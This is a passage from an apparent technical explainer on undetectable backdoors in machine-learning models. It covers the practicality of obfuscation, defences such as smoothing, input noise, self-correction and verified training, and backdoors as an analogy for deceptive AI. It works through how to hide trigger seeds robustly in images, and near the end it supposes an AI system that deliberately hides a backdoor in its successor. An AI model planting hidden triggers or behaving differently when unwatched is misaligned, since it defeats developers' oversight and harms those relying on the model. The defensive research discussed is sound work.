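Six matrices give eight different secrets, and 256 matrices give 2¹²⁸. The user sees only disguised versions of these matrices, which can still be multiplied together. About ten years earlier, cryptographers tried to run entire programs through chains of disguised matrices, but that turned out to be insecure. Diamond iO uses the chain only to insert the input.

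For pseudorandom functions, this reduces the computation in the second stage from at least about L⁵ times that of decryption to about 1/L² times. Suegami and colleagues estimate that the stage now runs at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster and takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total evaluation time.

The obfuscator as a whole sped up by far less than a factor of 2¹¹⁸. If both estimates are close to exact and describe the same setting, the old second stage took around 300 times as long as the entire new evaluation, so the total time fell only a few hundredfold. Decryption now takes nearly all of the running time. The paper's abstract, revised in June 2026, still describes iO as "far from practical", and *Obfuscation (Part II)* calls the new running time "planetary" and the old one "galactic".

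The speed comes with a weaker security guarantee. The proof assumes LWE, private-coin evasive LWE, and the new all-product LWE. Attacks in 2025 broke general versions of private-coin evasive LWE. All-product LWE is the assumption that the encodings for all 2ᴸ inputs, each with its own product of secret matrices, look random even when seen together. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami argues that adding a rounding step or choosing a suitable internal pseudorandom function blocks the recent attacks.

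### Four input bits

Suegami leads Machina iO, a small team at the Ethereum Foundation that is trying to turn this design into working software. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file.

A function of four bits has only 16 possible inputs, so if it outputs one bit, a table of its outputs fits in two bytes. Publishing that table is already perfect indistinguishability obfuscation, because equivalent circuits have the same table. The 50-gigabyte file is 25 billion times as large. With 64 input bits, however, the table would be about 2.3 billion gigabytes, and a cryptographic method would be worth having.

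The four-bit program also lacked parts of the full construction. Suegami's slides from mid-2025 list the gaps:

- The software could do only linear operations in the homomorphic part.
- It hid a key inside the program, not the program itself.
- The team had found that its first pseudorandom function could not be proved secure.
- The hashing step that extends the method from pseudorandom functions to general programs was missing.
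- The parameters might have been too small to be safe.

The team had implemented the new method for inserting input bits exactly as in the paper.

*Machina iO*, a roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that runs the project, set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. Versions from that spring listed the work as 10% or 20% complete. In the more detailed version, PSE reported a working circuit for homomorphic multiplication but had not yet implemented "noise refreshing", which should keep errors from building up as inputs get longer. That version also relaxed the target to either a 64-bit demonstration or a concrete estimate of its cost.

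The June revision of the Diamond iO paper includes cost estimates with realistic parameters, so the team may have met the softer target. There seems to be no public 64-bit demonstration yet. As of August 2026, the newest item in PSE's list of obfuscation posts was a series from May about decryption keys for homomorphic encryption.

### Local mixing

Local mixing, the other attempt to make obfuscation more efficient, does not use lattices. It takes a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different gates that do the same thing. A single replacement is easy to undo, but Canetti and co-authors hope that nobody can undo a very long series of them.

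Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) explains the current version. The obfuscator first makes the circuit reversible, so that each step can run backwards. Ordinary gates destroy information (AND gives 0 for 00, 01 and 10), so a long random sequence of them has only a few possible outputs. The reversible version uses one type of gate on three wires, A, B and C. The gate flips C unless A is 0 and B is 1, and leaves A and B unchanged. Two of these gates can replace one ordinary gate, so a two-bit adder with eight gates becomes a circuit with sixteen.

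Reversible gates are easy to disguise. For example, inserting the same gate twice in a row changes nothing, because the second copy undoes the first. The obfuscator can add such pairs anywhere, then rewrite them together with the neighbouring gates until the pairs are hard to recognise.

Reversibility also creates two leaks. A user could run the program backwards, or set its helper wires to values they should never have. A "hardening" step before the mixing prevents both. Another step rebuilds the circuit to remove patterns that mixing hides poorly.

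Developers have run 250,000 steps of local mixing on a random reversible circuit of 1,000 gates and published the result. But no proof shows that breaking local mixing would require solving a known hard problem. The case for it resembles that for hash functions, which people trust because decades of attacks have failed, but local mixing has no such history. *Obfuscation (Part III)* says it "sits on a graveyard of failed attempts at white-box cryptography", the practice of hiding keys in software. Hash functions needed thirty years of attack and repair, and the designers of local mixing hope to use AI to shorten that process to a few years.

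### A language model by comparison

How far are these programs from a large language model? A rough estimate needs a few assumptions. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and uses each of them once per token, in one multiplication and one addition on 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit multiplier takes about 320 gates, and adding the result to a 32-bit running total takes about 160 more. Ignoring everything else the model does, that makes

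10¹² × 480 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ gates per token.

A circuit has no memory of earlier tokens, so it must process an entire thousand-token prompt to produce the first word of a reply. This takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ gates. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token and would need fewer gates, but the estimate is unlikely to be off by enough to matter here.

The input is smaller. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so the prompt takes 17,000 bits.

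Machina iO's program has four input bits, and a function of four bits with a one-bit output never needs more than a few dozen gates. The language model therefore has about 4,000 times as many input bits and about 10¹⁶ times as many gates. Even the 1,000-gate circuit from local mixing is smaller by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁴. (Programmers had obfuscated simple password checks with longer inputs in the 2010s, but they used multilinear maps, which attackers have since broken.)

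If Machina iO's obfuscation time and storage grew only in proportion to the number of input bits, a program with 17,000 input bits would take about three years to obfuscate and fill more than 200 terabytes. Both would actually grow faster, because the matrices also get larger as the input gets longer, and this estimate ignores the extra gates.

Suegami and Bottazzi's project proposal, *MachinaIO*, would obfuscate only a small program instead of the whole model. The user runs the encrypted model on their own computer and gives the small program the encrypted result, with a proof that it was computed correctly. The program checks the proof before decrypting the result. The number of gates in the model then hardly affects the obfuscator, but the user has to run a trillion-parameter model under homomorphic encryption and prove every step.

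The input also gets longer, because suitable proofs take up more than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, which is 20,000 times what the demonstration could handle. To match the security proof, some parameters would have to grow on the order of 2ᴸ for L input bits. The team plans to ignore this requirement until it builds something for production. Smaller parameters don't necessarily make a program breakable, but the security proof doesn't cover a program that uses them.

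The backdoor in the circuit theorem would be much easier to obfuscate than a language model. It needs a pseudorandom function with perhaps 128 input bits, only 32 times as many as in the demonstration. If the Machina iO team reaches 64 bits with a complete construction, someone could probably build a small working version of the theorem's attack, though the backdoored function would have no practical use.

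So a bank that buys a loan model today has no reason to worry about a backdoor hidden with iO, though backdoors that need no obfuscation, such as the one covered by random noise in an image classifier's weights, already run on ordinary networks. The theorem still limits what anyone can prove about defence. If one-way functions exist, a proof that some efficient method protects every polynomial-size circuit would also prove that no polynomial-time iO exists, even one far too slow to use in practice. Researchers who want a provable defence must therefore assume something about the model, such as how it was trained or what kind of function it computes.

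The practical gap could close quickly. Buterin compares iO today to SNARKs (short proofs that a computation was done correctly) in 2010, and imagines an obfuscator that takes a day on a powerful graphics processor. Proof systems went from theory to wide use in about a decade. In an interview for *A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026), the cryptographer Daniel Wichs credits a huge engineering effort, driven largely by blockchains.

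Witness encryption, a relative of iO, may already be closer to practical use. It locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a chosen puzzle can open it. *Stanford Professor's Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous* (Torpey, 2026) describes a November preprint with a witness encryption scheme that its developers say is practical on an ordinary laptop. Witness encryption can be built from iO, but nobody knows how to build iO from witness encryption, so the preprint doesn't give an attacker a way to hide a program.

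### Obfuscation without a proof

An attacker who can't wait for iO could scramble the model by hand, adding junk operations, splitting up constants and rearranging the code. This takes little effort, and the scrambled model can run at close to normal speed. It might also be enough, because the backdoor may only have to go undetected during a few weeks of inspection before the bank starts using the model.

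Scrambling has a poor record, however. Participants in a 2021 contest broke all 97 submitted programs by extracting the signing key that each was meant to hide. A bank has an easier job, since it can reject the model as soon as it finds signs of a backdoor, without working out how to trigger it. The bank can also keep the file and try again with better tools. The consultancy can test its scrambling against known attacks, but it has no evidence that the scrambling will resist future ones.

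Special hardware would hide the switch more reliably. The consultancy could put the secret part of the model in a tamper-resistant chip, which would give the bank only black-box access to that part. But the bank could refuse to buy a model on those terms.

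## What can a defender still do, and what follows for trained AI systems?

A bank that can't read a model's code can still try to certify the model before using it, flag suspicious applications as they arrive, clean up the model's answers without looking for a backdoor, or check how the seller made the model. The table shows how well these defences work against four backdoors. "Fails" means that no efficient method succeeds in general, under the cryptographic assumptions behind the backdoor.

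| Backdoor | Certify the model | Flag an input at runtime | Neutralise without finding | Inspect how it was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check in a classifier | Fails with queries alone, works with the code | Works with the code | Works if tiny edits shouldn't change the answer | Works |
| Tampered random features | Fails | No proof either way | Works if tiny edits shouldn't change the answer | Fails if the seller makes the random draws |
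| Obfuscated neural network | Fails | Works if the defender can predict the honest answer | Works against the published version | Works |
| Obfuscated pseudorandom function | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works if the record contains the key |

Certification does worst. But the backdoors that defeat it even when the defender has the code work only if honest sellers also obfuscate or if, as Choudhary and colleagues point out, the network has a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution.

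### Noise and paraphrasing

The neural-network backdoor that Kalavasis and colleagues built has fragile triggers. The secret seed and the signature sit in the low-order digits of the application, so the bank can destroy them by changing those digits before it runs the model. If the bank keeps the first 20 binary digits of each number and randomizes the rest, a 128-bit seed survives with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. If the network's steepness is L = 100, the honest score moves by at most about 100/2²⁰, or 0.0001, so only applications very close to the threshold could get a different decision.

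For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest using a second model to correct typos in the prompt. If the attacker hides the seed in the choice of synonyms instead, the second model could paraphrase the whole prompt. If a paraphrase preserves each hidden bit with probability 90%, all 128 bits survive only about once in 700,000 attempts. But the user has to trust the second model, and a paraphrase may lose details that matter.

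Kalavasis and colleagues reply that modified attacks could get around these fixes. They compare this to the history of backdoors in cryptography, where each defence has led to a new attack, and see their main contribution as showing that such vulnerabilities exist. Their proof of undetectability works for any efficient rule that reads the seed from the input, so an attacker could choose a rule that tolerates errors, though they don't construct such an attack. If the attacker repeats every bit nine times and the circuit takes majority votes, the whole seed survives the paraphrase about 89% of the time, assuming independent errors. The prompt then needs 1,152 places to hide a bit instead of 128.

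Photographs have enough room for this. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker could divide 128,000 of the brightness values, which run from 0 to 255, into 128 groups of 1,000. The attacker then hides one bit in each group by shifting its average to an even multiple of 4 for a 0 or an odd multiple of 4 for a 1, which changes each value by at most 4. If the defender adds random noise of about 10 to every value, the noise mostly cancels out within each group and the averages move by only about 0.3, so the circuit can still read the seed.

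The loan application has much less room. After the bank randomises everything beyond the 20th digit, the application's 20 numbers have 400 reliable digits left, which is too few for a seed and signature of 640 bits. The seed alone would fit into digits 14 to 20 of each number, but putting it there could change a salary by up to about $120. To destroy it, the bank would have to randomise everything after the 13th digit, which could move honest applicants' scores by up to 0.012. As the bank randomises more digits, the attacker has to make more noticeable edits, and the bank's scores become less precise.

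### Smoothing

In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues had already proposed a way to "immunize" a model while it runs. Their method resembles randomised smoothing, a standard defence against small malicious edits to the input. In randomised smoothing, the defender runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer.

Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, give the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p of noisy copies gets the winning answer. The smoothed model then gives the same answer to every input within a distance of

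σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this distance is about 1.16, so no smaller edit can change the answer. With p = 0.6 it is only 0.13. More noise can protect against larger edits, but it also blurs real differences between applicants, and with enough noise everyone gets the same decision.

Smoothing assumes that the model is right about most inputs near the one in question. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that violates this assumption. A tax authority buys a model that screens filings for fraud, and the developer has programmed it to clear everyone on a secret whitelist. The model is wrong about a whitelisted person's filing and every similar one, so all the noisy copies get the same wrong answer. Its overall accuracy hardly changes, because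 the whitelist covers a tiny share of all filings.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model far from the suspect input. They compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The idea goes back to work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Alam and Saalmann illustrate it with polynomials over a finite field, where all arithmetic is modulo a prime. Suppose the correct answers are given by a polynomial of degree d, and the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs. To find the answer at an input x*, the defender draws a random line through x* and queries the model at d + 1 other points on it. Each of these points, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, so the model is right on all of them with probability at least 2/3. When it is, its answers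 determine the polynomial along the line, including the value at x*. Repeating this with fresh lines and taking the most common answer makes errors rare.

For example, suppose the correct answer for an input (a, b) is 3a + 7b modulo 97. For (5, 12), the correct answer is 2, but a backdoored model outputs 50. The defender picks a random direction, say (10, 4), and queries the model one and two steps away, at (15, 16) and (25, 20), where it correctly outputs 60 and 21. Correct answers change by a constant amount modulo 97 with each step, so the answer at (5, 12) must be 2 × 60 − 21 = 99, which is 2 modulo 97. The planted answer has no effect because the defender never queries the model at (5, 12).

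The formal goal is for every sufficiently accurate model, with or without a backdoor, to lead to essentially the same cleaned output, so that the attacker's choices make almost no difference. That output must also be accurate on average. The procedure must take far fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could train one instead. The only security assumption is about the true labels. The model's accuracy doesn't have to be assumed, because the defender can check it on a modest number of clean examples.

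This almost reverses the backdoor game that Christiano and colleagues studied, in which the attacker chooses the original function and the trigger is random. Here the attacker can't choose the correct labels but may choose the input. The defender also needs only black-box access and doesn't have to recover an original model's exact answer.

A local version of the defence cleans the answer to one input, x*, at a time. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works when the true labels are close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of real numbers, and inputs are drawn uniformly from a bounded convex region. The main difficulty is choosing points on a line through x* so that each one is uniformly distributed over the whole region. Drawing them uniformly along the line doesn't achieve this. In a 20-dimensional ball, for example, only about one random point in a million lies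 within half the radius of the centre, but half of the points drawn uniformly along a radius do. The researchers found a sampling method that meets both requirements.

For linear functions, the method needs no clean examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n. Relearning the function would take at least on the order of n examples. The method loses precision because the queried points are usually far from x*, and small errors grow when the line is extended. If the model is within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs, the cleaned answer is within δ. With 20 inputs, a model accurate to 0.0001 gives cleaned answers accurate to 0.04, and the attacker can still choose where in that margin the answer falls. A refined version uses some clean examples to remove any systematic bias, if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

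The precision needed for polynomials is much harder to achieve. For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, errors grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants. That factor is about 5.8 million for a cubic polynomial in 20 variables.

### Cleaning a whole model

The global version produces a complete clean model. It applies to functions of uniformly random bits, with each bit written as 1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. The majority of three bits, for example, is

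½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is τ-heavy if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in absolute value, so this one is ½-heavy. A model that agrees with the function almost everywhere has almost the same weights. The defender can therefore find the parities with large weights by querying the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. The algorithm almost certainly returns the same list whatever the attacker did. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights of the listed parities from clean examples.

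For yes-or-no labels, the proof requires the model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)². For the majority of three bits, this limit is 1 in 576. The theorem also covers decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of the number of input bits. With 1,024 bits and depth 10, τ is 2/1,024, so the model may be wrong on at most about 1 input in 38 million. The defender can clean a model that accurate in polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class from random examples alone, so an untrusted model can be useful here.

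### Why the method doesn't cover all circuits

These methods work out the answer at one input from the answers at others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that this fails when the true labels are random and so have no structure to exploit. A defender with k clean examples and q queries then learns nothing about the label of any other input, and a learner without the model could do just as well with on the order of k + q examples. Polynomial-size circuits can also produce labels that look this unstructured to anyone without the key, because they include pseudorandom functions.

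White-box access doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an efficient repair method, given the original circuit f and a random input x, returns f's answer 90% of the time. Anyone can check whether the repaired answer matches the circuit's own answer. If the match rate were noticeably different for the backdoored circuit g and its trigger t, this check would distinguish (g, t) from (f, x), which the circuit theorem rules out. So the method must also return g's wrong answer on about 90% of triggers.

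For yes-or-no answers, repairing an answer and flagging a trigger are almost the same task. If a defender can work out the correct answer, they can flag a wrong one, and if they know that an input is a trigger, they can reverse the model's answer. This doesn't work for generated text, because a prompt can have many good replies.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) began a theoretical comparison of mitigation and detection for adversarial inputs, which exploit a model's weaknesses without requiring a planted backdoor. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss have since rewritten the paper as *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026). For every learnable classification task, when the attacker has quadratically more computing power than the defender, either a defence exists or some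 attack fools every defender in the class.

For generative tasks, by contrast, Gluch and colleagues prove under several strong cryptographic assumptions that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. Local cleaning also runs after the input arrives, but their theorem doesn't show that it would stop a backdoor planted in a language model. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would allow this kind of self-correction.

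### Checking how the seller made the model

A bank can avoid having to read a model by controlling how the seller makes it. The simplest policy is to refuse anything that doesn't look like the product of ordinary training. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues objected on these grounds to the obfuscated impostor models that Moitra and colleagues had proposed. The policy blocks both obfuscated backdoors in the table, but it misses tampered random features, which look just like ordinary ones.

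The bank could demand the full training record, including the data, the code and every random draw. Even this would not expose the random-features backdoor, because the tampered draws look random. The bank has to supply the randomness itself, and then make sure that the seller uses it. Alam and Saalmann describe a way to do this with a SNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. It could work as follows:

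1. The bank and the seller agree on the training data and a readable training program.
2. The bank supplies the random bits.
3. The seller trains the model and produces a SNARK showing that the program, run on those data and random bits, outputs these weights.
4. The bank checks the proof, which is much faster than repeating the training.

The program has to be readable because a proof of "honest training" would not rule out a backdoor that the agreed program itself planted in its last step. A zero-knowledge SNARK reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves, so in principle a seller could deliver an obfuscated model and prove that it had added no switch, while keeping the original weights secret. This would weaken the argument that protecting trade secrets requires buyers to accept obfuscated models on trust.

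If the bank wants to keep its data private, the two sides can train the model together using secure two-party computation, which hides each side's data from the other. Alam and Saalmann note that making either method efficient enough for large models would take a lot of practical work.

Neither method checks the data, so a seller can follow the agreed program exactly and still supply examples that teach the model a backdoor. But Kaneko's limit on poisoning then applies, which makes this attack weaker than editing the weights.

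For the circuit theorem, the useful part of the record is the pseudorandom function's key. This key is a short explanation of the backdoor, and no efficient method can extract the key from the circuit.

### Backdoors as a model of deceptive AI

Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and to behave differently when they are missing. In the analogy, the original function f is a fully cooperative system, the backdoored function g is the deceptive one, and the distribution D is its training data. A trigger is an input on which the deceptive system stops cooperating. Runtime detection fits this case well because developers can monitor a system while people use it.

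The paper acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. The attacker in the game must make a backdoor work for a random trigger, but a deceptive AI doesn't have to meet this requirement, and its behaviour has to come from its architecture and training data. A defence that relies on the random trigger may therefore fail. Defences based on relearning have a further problem, because they use a process similar to the one that produced the deception. The researchers are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might recognise the part of the network that detects whether it is in training.

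They don't expect ordinary training to produce their obfuscated circuit, but they find it much more plausible that training produces a network that is obfuscated in a looser sense, meaning too tangled for anyone to reverse-engineer. They hope developers could still detect triggers because they have access to the entire training process, including the data, which they compare to the key in the theorem.

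The comparison is encouraging because ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, and developers can save every step of it. But the key is a single string that the defender knows how to use. The record of training a large model is enormous, and nobody has shown that it contains anything as easy to use. It may also lack a fully cooperative version of the system to compare with the final one.

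### Explanations that exist and explanations that someone can find

A later conjecture from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes one part of this hope more precise. Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, as an attempt to formalise the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always happens for a reason.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs whose last n bits are 0, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, we would expect this to happen for about a thousand of the roughly one million such inputs. If it happened for none of them, that would be an extreme coincidence, with a probability of around e⁻¹⁰²⁴ if the outputs were independent.

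According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm V with two properties:

- For every circuit in which the coincidence occurs, there is a string π of polynomial length that makes V accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no such string exists.

The string π serves as the explanation. Obfuscation doesn't obviously refute the conjecture, because π can contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's random bits. V can then rerun the obfuscator, compare the result with the circuit it received, and check an explanation of the simpler original, if such an explanation exists.

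However, the conjecture doesn't require that anyone can find π, which could be as hard to recover as the backdoor key. So even if the conjecture were proved, developers might still be unable to obtain explanations from the training process.

ARC has said its confidence in its overall research agenda rests partly on the conjecture, which many theoretical computer scientists think is false. Hilton, one of the researchers behind the circuit theorem, has written that ARC would have to abandon it if the coincidence turned out to be common in random reversible circuits, but he thinks this is very unlikely.

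By the time ARC published the conjecture, it had stopped working on it directly. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes ARC's current goal as predicting properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests before then might never reveal the problem, but from 2032 onwards it could affect every input. He argued that examining a model's internals is more promising than testing its outputs, and reported experiments on small language models with one to four layers.

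Such estimates are limited in the worst case. The obfuscated constant-0 circuit with a secret trigger outputs 1 with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, and no efficient method can tell this from zero. A trained network may be far easier to analyse, and a useful estimate doesn't have to distinguish such tiny probabilities from zero.

*Returning to ARC*, by the centre's returning executive director, describes ARC's aim as finding mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour and then using them to detect and address misalignment. The hope that training records could help a defender remains largely untested. ARC doesn't seem to have published a version of the backdoor game in which the defender receives the training history.

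### Does the worst case matter?

Learning is subject to a similar hardness result. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every polynomial-size circuit. Engineers can still train useful networks because the tasks people care about have far more structure than a pseudorandom function. Defences might likewise work well on the networks that training produces, even though no efficient defence works on every circuit.

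The backdoor in the theorem is also an odd model of deception, because it changes one unpredictable answer on one exact input. A system that misbehaves from 2032 onwards would have to recognise the date in many different inputs, and would probably use much the same mechanism each time. A defender who understood that mechanism could catch many triggers at once. This is a reason for optimism but not a guarantee, since nobody has proved that training produces mechanisms a defender can understand.

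But engineers can rely on unproved learning methods much more safely than on unproved defences. Testing on fresh data reveals when a model has learned badly, whereas a backdoor that a defence misses goes unnoticed until a trigger arrives, perhaps years later. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to any promise to protect arbitrary models by inspecting their weights alone, but only weak evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers.

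The case for optimism also depends on nobody having designed the network to deceive. It doesn't cover a supplier who edits the weights, or an AI system that helps build its successor and deliberately hides something in it. Either could choose a function because it is unpredictable, as the attacker in the theorem does. Developers would then need a record of those edits as well as of the original training run.
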